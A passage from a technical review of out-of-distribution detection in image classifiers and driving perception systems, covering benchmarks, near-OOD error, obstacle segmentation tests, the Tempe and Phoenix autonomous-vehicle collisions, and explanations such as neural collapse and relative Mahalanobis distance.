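| Culturally specific concepts | 69.9% | 38.9% | 38.5% |
| Unusual environments | 67.5% | 42.6% | 50.8% |
| Unusual viewpoint or scale | 67.5% | 47.2% | 57.2% |
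| Text that conflicts with the picture | 79.0% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Synthetic and fictional things | 84.1% | 68.9% | 86.0% |

The best model on both sets, EVA02-L/14 from 2023, recognised 79.8% of the full set and 59.6% of the hard subset. The four SigLIP2 models from 2025 got between 49% and 54% on the hard subset. They did very well on fictional things, but fine distinctions remained the hardest category. That fits the near-OOD results, because a detector must tell similar things apart to catch a close relative of a known class.

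A name-based detector depends directly on this kind of recognition. Adding "tractor" to the list helps only if the model matches the picture with that word; otherwise, "truck" still gets the highest score.

Progress over time is harder to judge. Average recognition on the hard subset was 22.8% for models from 2021, 48.4% for 2022, 41.1% for 2023, 51.4% for 2024 and 52.4% for 2025. The first jump is partly due to how the subset was chosen. All five models from 2021 are versions of OpenAI's CLIP, and the subset consists of pictures on which one of them did badly. On the full set, the rise from 2021 to 2025 is smaller, from 61.6% to 72.5%. The dip in 2023 is at least partly due to two weak DataComp models, which recognised 10.6% and 0.5% of the hard subset. Without them, the 2023 average would be 46.2%.

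The hard subset probably also contains mislabelled pictures. Luo and colleagues checked by hand that the files were usable, but relied on the filters to deal with ordinary web-search errors. The last filter keeps pictures that match their phrase poorly, including those that don't show the concept at all. It may therefore concentrate these errors, and some of the apparent failures may be correct behaviour. The size of the subset also depends heavily on the first filter's threshold, ranging from about 5,000 to 17,000 pictures when the threshold shifts by up to 5%.

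Luo and colleagues also ran a conventional detection test, which shows that such tests are a poor measure of recognition. With pet photographs as the known set, AUROC was 83.0 for the full set and 83.1 for the hard subset, although models recognise the two at very different rates. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, the figures were 39.5 and 40.2, so the detector tended to score the benchmark's unusual pictures as more familiar than the known ones.

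OODBench, from February 2026, tests chat models that answer questions about pictures. It uses OOD in yet another sense, for ordinary objects, such as those in street scenes, that are marginal to the picture or look unusual. Lin and colleagues used CLIP and BLIP-2, another vision-language model, to score pairs of pictures and object names. They put the pairs that both models handled badly into a hard set of about 18,000, then asked each chat model whether the object was in the picture.

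Most models were 20% to 30% less accurate on the hard set than on ordinary pairs, and GPT-4o was 26% less accurate. Models often missed objects that were there, and LLaVA-NeXT and DeepSeek-VL missed more than half of them. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the hard set by about 10% for three of the models, including Gemini.

Most of these models date from 2024, so the figures may not apply to multimodal models in late 2026. Part of the drop also comes from selecting pictures that two other models did poorly on. OODBench tests whether a model can recognize a familiar object, not whether it can detect that an object belongs to no known class.

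### The near-OOD gap on the strongest networks

The pessimistic results on older networks are out of date for new classes that people can name. The table gives the lowest error that any of Müller and Hein's 16 detectors reached on each network. Every figure is optimistic because the best detector was chosen after the test.

| Network | NINCO | Near-OOD average | Far-OOD average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
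| ResNet-50 | 56.9% | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L, ImageNet-1K only | 42.1% | 51.9% | 24.6% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 18.4% | 31.2% | 10.5% |
| EVA02-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21K and other data | 18.6% | 28.1% | 10.3% |

Near-OOD error falls by more than half from the ResNet-50 to EVA02-L, and the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD error shrinks from 30 points to 18. But far-OOD error falls even faster, so the gap widens in relative terms. The ResNet-50 misses about twice as many near-OOD images as far-OOD ones, while EVA02-L misses nearly three times as many.

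About two thirds of the improvement from the ResNet-50 to the pretrained ConvNeXtV2-L comes with the larger training collection, and the other third with the better network. A team that has to train from scratch on its own images, as Han and colleagues did with plankton, can't count on the gain that comes with the larger collection.

The choice of network also matters more than the choice of detector. Plain MSP on EVA02-L has a near-OOD error of 38.3%, far below the ResNet-50's error with any detector. Switching from MSP to ViM on EVA02-L lowers the error by another 10 points.

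The gap has closed furthest on NINCO, where the best networks now miss fewer than one in five novel pictures. Label errors in SSB-hard make progress there harder to judge. Scale has helped very little on the novel pictures that Rozumnyi and colleagues found among ImageNet's known ones. EVA02-L still accepts most of those novel pictures as known.

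## Road scenes: obstacle benchmarks and two collisions

In nearly all the tests so far, the detector makes one decision per picture. A frame from a car's camera may show a road, five cars, a pedestrian and a tractor, and an alarm for the whole frame wouldn't identify which of them to avoid. For road scenes, researchers therefore rate each pixel or object separately.

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. Most of the segmentation networks below were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs with 19 evaluation classes such as road, building, person, car and bicycle. MSP and similar scores can be applied to each pixel without modification, because the network computes class probabilities for each one.

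Below, "object detector" always means the network that draws boxes around the objects it finds and gives each box a class and a confidence. A novelty score then rates each box. According to *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026), this is harder than rating whole images because the system has to locate objects, handle several at once and cope with partial detections. Methods that score pixels also cover the whole image, but if the object detector draws no box around the tractor, the tractor gets no score.

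Rarity also becomes a bigger problem. In one road test described below, obstacles cover 0.12% of the pixels and ordinary road covers 39%, with the rest excluded. Because AUROC doesn't account for rarity, the pixel benchmarks rank methods by average precision, the metric Ahmed and Courville preferred.

### Fishyscapes: dogs and sofas pasted into streets

Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, put unfamiliar objects into familiar streets. Their benchmark has three parts:

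- Static contains Cityscapes scenes with objects cut from another photo collection, such as airplanes, birds, boats, bottles, cats, cows, dogs, sheep and sofas.
- Web uses objects from recent internet pictures, and the plan was to replace them every three months so that developers couldn't tune their methods to a fixed set.
- Lost & Found contains real photographs of small hazards on the road, taken with the same camera setup as Cityscapes.

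Most of these objects are far-OOD for a network trained to recognize cars, people and buildings, but that doesn't guarantee that a detector will flag them. In one of Blum and colleagues' examples, a segmentation network confidently labels a tiger as a person.

Pasting makes variety easy to produce, but a detector might respond to a pasted object's edges or lighting instead of its class. Blum and colleagues adjusted colours and blurred outlines to reduce this, and included the real photographs as a check. They also added artificial fog to some of the Static backgrounds, and a detector must not flag that fog. They concluded that no method they tested was accurate enough for safety-critical use.

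### SegmentMeIfYouCan: real anomalies and obstacles

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real photographs. Its anomaly track has 100 pictures from the web with 26 types of object, including animals and unfamiliar vehicles, anywhere in the scene. Its obstacle track has 327 pictures of roads with 31 types of object lying on them, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Chan and colleagues keep the labels private and score submissions themselves to discourage tuning on the test images.

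A large animal can cover as many pixels as hundreds of small obstacles, so pixel scores say little about how many objects a method finds. Chan and colleagues therefore also count objects, using an adjusted overlap:

$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat K|}{|(k \cup \hat K) \setminus A|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of pixels in a real object, $\hat K$ contains all flagged regions that touch it, and $A$ contains the pixels of other real objects. Suppose two crates of 100 pixels each stand side by side and the method flags both as one region. The ordinary overlap for each crate is 100/200, or 50%, as if the method had missed half of it. The adjusted overlap leaves out the other crate's pixels and gives 100%. This suits driving, because a car needs to avoid both crates whether or not the method separates them.

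The table gives pixel-level average precision (AP) and an F1 score averaged over several overlap thresholds. Missed objects and false regions both lower F1. The last column gives results on a cleaned version of the test set from LostAndFound, the source of Fishyscapes' real photographs.

| Method | Anomalies, AP | Anomalies, F1 | Obstacles, AP | Obstacles, F1 | LostAndFound, AP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
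| MSP | 28.0 | 5.9 | 15.7 | 6.9 | 30.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 20.0 | 2.9 | 20.9 | 5.5 | 55.0 |
| Embedding density | 37.5 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 61.7 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 12.9 | 37.2 | 9.5 | 57.1 |
| SynBoost | 56.4 | 11.5 | 70.3 | 40.4 | 81.8 |
| Maximized entropy | 85.5 | 34.5 | 85.1 | 54.2 | 77.9 |

Random scoring would get an AP of about 14 on the anomaly track and 0.3 on the obstacle track, so the Mahalanobis score is only slightly better than chance on anomalies. Methods built for street scenes do better. Image resynthesis, for example, reconstructs the picture from what the network recognised and finds where the reconstruction differs from the original.

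Maximized entropy, the best method on both tracks, trains the network to make uncertain predictions on outlier images, much like outlier exposure. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) applies the same idea to object detectors, using synthetic outliers.

Even the best method, maximized entropy, missed 136 of 388 obstacles and flagged 151 false regions, where an obstacle counts as found if the adjusted overlap exceeds 25%. MSP missed 255 obstacles and flagged 1,494 false regions. Chan and colleagues chose each method's threshold using the test labels, which wouldn't be available on the road.

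These scores date from the benchmark's launch, and newer methods have since beaten some of them. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) reports that its method, ContMAV, ranked first on three of the benchmark's five metrics, including mean F1, but fourth on average precision and sixth on overlap. The obstacle track was still widely used when Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk reviewed the field in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025).

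### How near the unfamiliar objects are

Stuffed toys and tree stumps don't resemble cars or people, so the obstacle track mostly tests detectors on far-OOD objects. The anomaly track includes some unfamiliar vehicles, but Chan and colleagues excluded ambiguous regions from scoring, noting that the boundary between a car, a van and a rickshaw is unclear. This keeps the labels reliable but leaves out some of the objects a network is most likely to mistake for a known class.

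A variant of the older BDD-Anomaly test comes closer to near-OOD. Victor Besnier and colleagues treated motorcycles and trains as unknown classes but kept bicycles as a known one, so a network has to recognise that a motorcycle is not a bicycle. This is the same kind of problem as the tractor and the truck. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* also tests ContMAV on this variant.

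The two SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks and LostAndFound therefore test the effects of size, rarity and changes of scene more than the effect of resemblance. Low scores on these benchmarks can't be evidence that detectors miss novel objects that closely resemble known classes.

### A new road surface looks like an obstacle

The table shows that embedding density performs much worse when the streets themselves change. This method estimates how probable a pixel's features are, given the features of Cityscapes images. Its average precision is 61.7 on LostAndFound, which used the Cityscapes camera setup, but only 0.8 on the obstacle track, which includes unfamiliar road surfaces, snow and night scenes. To catch 95% of obstacle pixels, it must also flag 10% of the ordinary road on LostAndFound and 46% on the obstacle track.

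Chan and colleagues attribute the drop to the change of setting. The size of the drop makes this convincing, although the objects differ too. The Mahalanobis score's average precision also falls by more than half, from 55.0 to 20.9, but its false-alarm rate at the 95% threshold stays at about 13%. Maximized entropy does slightly better on the obstacle track than on LostAndFound, so the harm depends on both the method and the metric.

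Chan and colleagues collected another 85 pictures taken at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but left them out of their experiments because the pictures differed so much from the training data. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticizes existing tests for relying too heavily on city streets like those in Cityscapes, and introduces a benchmark, ComsAmy, with varied weather, more complicated driving scenes and a wider range of anomalies.

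### CODA: unusual objects from real drives

For *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched existing driving recordings for objects that were both unusual and in the way. (This is Kaican Li, not the Li who criticised the whole approach to OOD detection.) They found 5,937 such objects, in 34 classes, across 1,500 scenes from Germany, Singapore and China. More than 90% of the objects belong to classes that common driving datasets don't cover, such as dogs and strollers. Traffic cones and barriers make up the majority. The remaining objects, less than 10%, are unusual examples of common classes, such as an odd-looking cyclist.

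Most of the scenes came from a collection of about a million, which they searched as follows:

1. Group the points from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, into separate objects, and draw a box around each one in the camera picture.
2. Use a segmentation network to remove buildings, vegetation and other background.
3. Run a strong object detector and remove everything it recognises as a common object.
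4. Check the remaining scenes by hand, correct the boxes and add objects that the search missed.

The first three steps removed about 90% of the scenes, and the manual check left 1,057, or roughly one in a thousand.

Li and colleagues then tested object detectors trained on three large driving datasets. They measured average recall, which is the share of objects the network draws a box around, averaged over looser and stricter standards for how well the box fits. ORE is an object detector designed to label objects of unknown classes as "unknown".

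| Object detector and training data | Its own test set | All CODA objects | Common classes in CODA | New classes in CODA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RetinaNet, BDD100K | 40.4% | 12.8% | 27.5% | 9.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 40.7% | 10.7% | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| Deformable DETR, Waymo | 49.8% | 7.3% | 28.5% | 5.2% |
| ORE, SODA10M | 59.7% | 8.3% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

The best network tested scored 12.8%. When the two boxes need only overlap by half their combined area, the best result rises to 25.2%.

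Much of the fall is expected, because ordinary object detectors learn to treat objects outside their class list, such as strollers, as background. The fall on common classes is more surprising. The networks had trained on pedestrians, cyclists and cars, but their recall on these classes was still more than 21 points lower on average than on their own test sets. Some of this may come from the change of country and camera, and CODA provides no way to separate that from the effect of the objects' unusual appearance.

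The search also made the test harder, because step 3 removed objects that an object detector already recognised and left those that were difficult to find. Li and colleagues note that recall is lower on the scenes selected this way than on CODA as a whole (10.2% against 12.8% for RetinaNet).

The same step probably removed many near-OOD objects. If the object detector had confidently labelled a tractor as a truck, the search would have discarded the tractor as a common object. CODA therefore mostly contains objects that networks fail to detect, and fewer that they misclassify as familiar ones.

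A method that doesn't rely on object classes can find more unfamiliar objects. Li and colleagues tested their lidar search on the CODA scenes from Germany, which they had chosen without using it. The search found 45% of large objects, compared with 8% for Faster R-CNN and 22% for the better of two anomaly detectors.

### Unknown objects that get no box

CODA measures whether a network finds an object, but not whether a novelty score then flags it. Xuefeng Du and colleagues introduced the usual test for that second step in 2022 with VOS, a method that trains object detectors on artificial outliers. Their test scores only the boxes the network draws, so it ignores novel objects the network misses. The known data is either PASCAL VOC, which has 20 everyday classes, or BDD100K, a driving dataset. The novel pictures come from COCO and OpenImages, two general photo collections. The test assumes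 that these pictures contain no known objects, so every box the network draws on them counts as a mistake to flag.

In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found two faults in this. Some of the novel pictures do contain known objects, often people or dining tables, the same contamination Bitterwolf and colleagues found in the ImageNet tests. The metrics also ignore objects that the detector draws no box around. When the known data was BDD100K, Faster R-CNN drew no boxes on 59% of the OpenImages pictures, so the reported AUROC covered only the other 41%.

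They removed the overlaps by hand and sorted the novel pictures by how closely they resembled the training data. For networks trained on PASCAL VOC, the near group includes zebras, bears, leopards, laptops and beds, which resemble known classes such as horses, dogs, cats, televisions and couches, while the far group contains less similar objects. They call the tests for BDD100K "farther" because everyday photographs resemble its driving scenes even less.

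The system can flag an unknown object, mistake it for a known class, or ignore it. The table gives the share of labelled unknown objects with each outcome, for Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL VOC and tested on COCO. Montoya and colleagues report the first two shares, and the ignored share is the remainder.

| Score | Near: flagged | Near: mistaken | Near: ignored | Far: flagged | Far: mistaken | Far: ignored |
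| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 10.2% | 33.5% | 56.3% | 5.2% | 15.2% | 79.6% |
| Energy | 24.8% | 16.0% | 59.2% | 9.9% | 9.8% | 80.3% |
| GEN | 26.1% | 14.3% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 8.7% | 80.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.2% | 44.6% | 55.2% | 0.1% | 20.6% | 79.3% |

More than half of the near objects and about four fifths of the far ones never get a matching box, and the novelty score can't change that. Montoya and colleagues point out that the system therefore flags a larger share of near objects than of far ones, which reverses the usual order. A network trained to find horses will often draw a box around a zebra but is unlikely to draw one around a spoon.

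They also conclude that near objects are more easily confused with known ones, as in image classification. This is true when the mistakes are counted as a share of all unknown objects, but near objects also get boxes about twice as often as far ones. Among objects with a box, the network mistakes 35% of the near ones and 44% of the far ones for a known class when GEN is used. With MSP, the figures are 77% and 75%. With another object detector, YOLOv8, GEN does worse on near objects (62% against 58%). The evidence here is therefore mixed on whether resemblance makes a novelty score fail once an object has a box.

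Most of this is not visible in AUROC. GEN on Faster R-CNN has an AUROC of 87.4 on the near COCO pictures and 84.5 on the far ones. The contrast is more extreme on the driving tests, where the best AUROC with Faster R-CNN is 97.7, but feature-based scores flag only about 9% of the unknown objects on average, and most other scores flag about 3%.

The shares depend on complete labels, but COCO and OpenImages contain unknown objects that nobody labelled. They also depend on the confidence at which the network keeps a box. Lowering it would reduce the number of ignored objects but produce more useless boxes.

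### Comparing a box with boxes of its own size

When the network does draw a box, the box's size and position affect the novelty score. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Donghoon Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows why this matters with an invented example. (Donghoon Lee is not the Lee of the Mahalanobis score or of DART.) Suppose known objects have an average novelty score of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large boxes. Unknown objects average 2 points higher for each box size, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1.

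Within either size, an unknown object outranks a known one 92% of the time. If one threshold covers both sizes, half of all pairs compare a small box with a large one. A small unknown object always outranks a large known one, but a large unknown object, at 2, almost never outranks a small known one, at 10. The AUROC falls to

$$\frac{92 + 92 + 100 + 0}{4} = 71$$

Their method, PLUM, therefore compares each box with known boxes like it:

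1. Average the network's features inside the box, taken from the last layer before the parts built only for the known classes, and scale the result to length one.
2. Compute the Mahalanobis distance to the closest class.
3. Compare that distance with those of known boxes in the same size range that also touch, or also don't touch, the edge of the picture, after correcting for the remaining effect of size.

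With $n$ such reference boxes, whose scores are $r_i$, the result for a box $b$ is

$$u(b) = \frac{1 + |\{i : r_i \ge S(b)\}|}{n+1}$$

A low value means that few known boxes look as unusual as the one being tested. In one example picture, the object detector labels a giraffe as a horse with 96% confidence. PLUM gives the giraffe a value of 0.002, compared with 0.92 for a real horse. With 999 reference boxes, 0.002 would mean that only one looked at least as unusual as the giraffe.

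If the system flags every box below 0.05, at most 5% of known boxes in each group will cause false alarms, as long as new boxes vary in the same way as the reference ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that boxes from the training pictures may not meet this condition. Rain or a new camera could also violate it.

On the 2022 test, PLUM reaches an AUROC of 95.1 and 97.5 with BDD100K as the known data, the best results among methods that use no external model. But the known and novel pictures in that test come from different collections, and Lee and colleagues cite an analysis in which most of VOS's advantage disappeared once both came from COCO. They propose a useful check, scoring boxes that contain no object. If the scores separate empty boxes in known pictures from empty boxes in novel ones, they reflect differences between the collections. The AUROC on the 2022 test also excludes every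 object that never got a box.

### Tempe, 2018: each new label erased the track

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) case page on its investigation, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, describes a modified Volvo SUV driving itself on a dry road that had street lighting, with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the victim as a 49-year-old woman walking a bicycle. She was crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

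The vehicle's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the NTSB's findings. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 100 metres in that time. But the system classified her as several different objects in turn and failed to predict that she would cross the vehicle's lane, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports.

*Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the two failures were connected because the system reset its tracking each time the label changed. A single position doesn't show speed, so a system that discards earlier positions can't tell a person crossing the road from an object standing in it. At an ordinary walking pace, Herzberg would have moved five or six metres between the first detection and the last two seconds before the collision. A continuous track would have shown that movement whatever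 the label was.

The table combines the accounts in Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*.

| Seconds before impact | Classification and predicted path | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | The system detects an object but doesn't predict that it will cross | None |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | The label changes several times, and each change resets the track | None that would avoid her |
| 1.5 | She is partly in the vehicle's lane, and the system treats her as an unmoving obstacle | It plans to steer around her |
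| Shortly afterwards | The system identifies a moving bicycle on a collision course | It abandons the plan, which had ignored her movement |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency | The vehicle is still travelling at 40 miles per hour |
| 0.2 | | It alerts the operator that it is slowing down, and she takes the wheel |

So the last relabelling corrected the predicted path, but only when the vehicle was about 20 metres away.

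Misclassification was one of several causes. *Blind Spot* reports that Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because these features behaved erratically. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) adds that the system did not recognise Herzberg as a jaywalking pedestrian. The operator was watching a video on a mobile device and didn't see her in time. Uber later claimed to the NTSB that its revised software would have identified her correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

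### Phoenix, 2023: a pickup truck towed backwards

On December 11, 2023, a driverless Waymo taxi in Phoenix struck a pickup truck being towed ahead of it. The pickup was facing backwards and, according to Future Transport News, stayed at a constant angle across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck kept driving, and a few minutes later a second Waymo taxi struck the same pickup. Neither taxi had passengers, nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor.

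Waymo (2024) says a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup led its software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. A vehicle normally travels in roughly the direction it faces, but a towed vehicle follows the tow truck regardless of its own orientation. A prediction based on the pickup's orientation would therefore have put it in the wrong place, though Waymo doesn't explain the error in this much detail.

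Waymo began updating its fleet on December 20 and finished on January 12, 2024. On February 14 it filed a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, according to CDLLife's *Waymo issues recall after two self-driving cars hit the same towed pickup* (2024). The explanation for the collisions comes from Waymo, and the press reports repeat it. The second collision supports it, because a fault in one vehicle is unlikely when a different taxi made the same mistake with the same pickup.

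### Familiar objects in unfamiliar arrangements

People, bicycles, pickups and tow trucks are all familiar classes on a road, but both collisions involved unusual arrangements of them. In one, a person was on foot beside a bicycle, away from a crosswalk. In the other, a pickup was moving in a direction it wasn't facing. Neither collision tested an OOD detector, so neither shows what one would have done.

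Road benchmarks hardly cover this kind of novelty, of which Ahmed and Courville's bed in a kitchen is another example. Chan and colleagues label everything that fits a Cityscapes class as "not anomaly", so a detector that flagged Herzberg or the pickup would lose points. Like Blum and colleagues, they also removed the LostAndFound scenes in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, because Cityscapes contains both. That was necessary for a consistent test of new classes, but it excluded some of the familiar hazards a car most needs to avoid.

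CODA's unusual examples of common classes come closest to testing novelty that resembles the training data, but they make up less than 10% of its objects. Its scores also measure only whether a network detects an object, which wasn't the only problem in Tempe. The system there detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the collision and still predicted her path wrongly. Fishyscapes puts objects in odd places, but the objects also belong to new classes, so its scores can't separate the effect of an odd location from that of a new class.

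The two collisions also differ in what a novelty score might have detected. A person pushing a bicycle shares features with both a pedestrian and a cyclist. The changing labels suggest that the classifier was undecided, and a confidence score can sometimes reflect that. In Phoenix, nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the software misclassified the pickup. A perfect detector of new classes would have treated the pickup as known, and the taxi would still have needed to predict correctly where the pickup was going.

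## Why close novelty is missed, and where the cases differ

When an object does belong to a new class, unlike those in the two road collisions, most accounts of why detectors miss it start from what the classifier had to learn:

1. Training rewards features that separate the known classes from each other. For cars, trucks, buses and cyclists, these might include height, a separate cab and the size of the wheels.
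2. Training doesn't reward features that separate the known classes from anything else. No known class has small front wheels and huge rear ones, so the network has no use for that difference.
3. A tractor has a high cab and big wheels, so its features land among those of the trucks.
4. Confidence scores and distance scores both depend on these features. If the tractor's features match a truck's, neither kind of score can separate them.

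Classifiers confidently mistake new classes for known ones when the two are very similar, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* calls the "familiarity trap."

### Dogs that land among cats

Li and colleagues (the critics of the whole approach, not the CODA team) produced this failure deliberately. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

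An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier can tell most dogs from cats, so the pictures contain enough information to do so. But a network that only has to separate cats from airplanes and trucks can rely on fur and ears, which dogs also have.

Detectors can miss a new class even when people see little resemblance between it and the training classes. Li and colleagues also trained a small network on only cars and trucks, and it labeled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labeled real trucks. Detection depends on resemblance in the features the network uses, which may be why class trees and visual similarity only partly predict which classes are hard to detect.

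A classifier trained on three very different classes is an extreme case, because it needs few features to separate them. An ImageNet classifier has to distinguish more than a hundred dog breeds, so it must learn far more features.

### How much of the error lies in the features

Li and colleagues measured how much the features of known and novel images overlap for ImageNet-1K. They used features from two ResNets and two vision transformers, with ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as the novel data. For each pairing of model and novel dataset, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on features labelled as known or novel, and tested it on features left out of training. Real detectors don't have such labels, but even with them the oracle couldn't cleanly separate the harder novel sets from the known images.

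They then asked how much the Mahalanobis score loses by using every direction in the feature space. They ran a principal component analysis on known and novel features together and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 strongest components, whichever gave the best AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. With $A$ for AUROC in percent, the error of the ordinary score splits into three parts:

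$$100 - A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(100 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{selected}} - A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant directions}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{selected}})}_{\text{other}}$$

If the ordinary score got 75, the score with selected components 87 and the oracle 93 (invented figures), the ordinary score's 25-point shortfall from 100 would have three parts: 7 points between the oracle and 100, 12 between the ordinary score and the score with selected components, and 6 between that score and the oracle.

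On the vision transformers, irrelevant directions explain nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle. The features held most of the information needed for detection, but the irrelevant directions obscured it in the score. Which directions are useful depends on the novelty. On a small vision transformer, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but worsened it on Textures and iNaturalist.

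Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call the first part of the error irreducible for any method that uses the features. Their oracle can only draw a flat boundary, and a new class surrounded by known ones might need a curved one, so the true minimum may be lower. The shortfall shrinks slowly with scale, but it was still more than 5 points on ImageNet-OOD for their largest model, a version of DINOv2.

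Confidence scores can also be low for familiar pictures, because many ImageNet pictures show several known objects and leave the classifier undecided between them. When Li and colleagues compared these multi-object pictures with ImageNet-OOD, AUROC was only about 60%. They also report near-chance results on the "striped" class of Textures, which they attribute to overconfidence. Some of those striped pictures show zebras, a known class, so part of that confidence is probably justified.

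### Missing features and squeezed features

Detectors can catch kitchens even though classifiers learn little about novelty. To explain this, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that detectors based on a classifier's outputs respond to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. Pictures of new classes tend to produce feature vectors with smaller norms and fewer strongly active features. On this account, a detector flags the kitchen because it has no wheels or windscreen, not because it has a sink, and misses the tractor because it has both wheels and a windscreen.

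The hypothesis also implies that a known object can make a detector miss a new one beside it. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) shows a picture of a dog and a shark in the sea, where only the dog is a known class. An ordinary classifier responded to the dog with 52.9% confidence.

Vector length alone is a weak test of the hypothesis, because Müller and Hein found that it varies strongly in some networks.

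Neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan and colleagues described in 2020, offers a geometric account of how the unused differences disappear. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, summarise it. (This is Yuanchao Wang, not the Wang who compared semantic and covariate shift.) Late in training, the features of each class gather tightly around the class average. The class averages, measured from the average of all features, end up equally long and equally far apart. With $C$ classes, the angle $\theta$ between any two of them satisfies

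$$\cos\theta = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

For airplanes, cats and trucks, the cosine is −1/2, so the averages lie 120 degrees apart, at the corners of a triangle. The triangle lies in a two-dimensional plane, although the network has hundreds of dimensions. A difference between dogs and cats can therefore affect a detector only if it appears in that plane or in the little variation left outside it.

This fits the dog experiment, but Li and colleagues did not measure collapse there. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) provides some evidence on timing. Ren, Fort and colleagues tracked a classifier of genetic sequences as its training accuracy rose from 88.6% to almost 100%. Its test accuracy also improved, from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score fell from 66.2% to 53.1%, as collapse would predict.

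Collapse is also never complete in practice. If it were, there would be no variation within a class for PLUS to measure.

### The relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues found that the plain distance had hidden information that was still in the features. They split the distance into separate directions, the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. If $\lambda_d$ is the variance of known pictures along direction $d$, and $l_d$ is how far a picture deviates from the class average in that direction, then

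$$\text{MD} = \sum_d \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

With CIFAR-100 as the known set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one, the novel images deviated clearly more than the known ones in the 120 directions with the largest variance, and about as much in the rest. The sum counts every direction, so the uninformative ones add noise.

Suppose 100 informative directions together add 20 points to a novel picture's distance, and the scores for familiar and novel pictures follow bell curves of equal width. Ordinary variation in those 100 directions has a standard deviation of about 14, which gives an AUROC of roughly 84%. Adding 500 uninformative directions raises the standard deviation to about 35 and lowers the AUROC to 66%.

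Their fix subtracts a second distance, $\text{MD}_0$, which treats all the training pictures as one cloud and ignores the classes:

$$S_{\text{RMD}}(x) = \min_k\, \big(\text{MD}_k(x) - \text{MD}_0(x)\big)$$

In a direction where the classes barely differ, the distribution of one class is nearly the same as that of all classes combined, so the two terms cancel. Only directions that separate the known classes then affect the score. In a simulation with a single informative direction, this cancellation raised AUROC from 83% to 100%.

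The table gives AUROC on their real tests. The first three networks learned only from the known data, and the last had large-scale pretraining.

| Network and test | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | MSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 known, CIFAR-10 novel | 74.91 | 81.01 | 80.14 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 known, CIFAR-100 novel | 88.49 | 89.71 | 89.27 |
| Genetic sequences | 53.10 | 68.98 | 66.53 |
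| Fine-tuned vision transformer, CIFAR-100 known, CIFAR-10 novel | 94.42 | 93.09 | 92.30 |

The fix does more to repair the Mahalanobis score than to solve near-OOD detection, since on the Wide ResNet it beats MSP by less than a point. It doesn't help the fine-tuned transformer at all. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because most of that network's features are already informative. On ImageNet-OOD, Li and colleagues likewise found that the fix helps ResNets but does little or nothing for vision transformers. They also found that using the novel pictures to choose directions always works better, so the known pictures reveal only some of the irrelevant directions.

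### What can be learned from known data alone

Part of this limit is mathematical. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about which novel data matter. For any detector, the novel class could look like the pictures that the detector scores as most familiar, in which case the detector would miss it.

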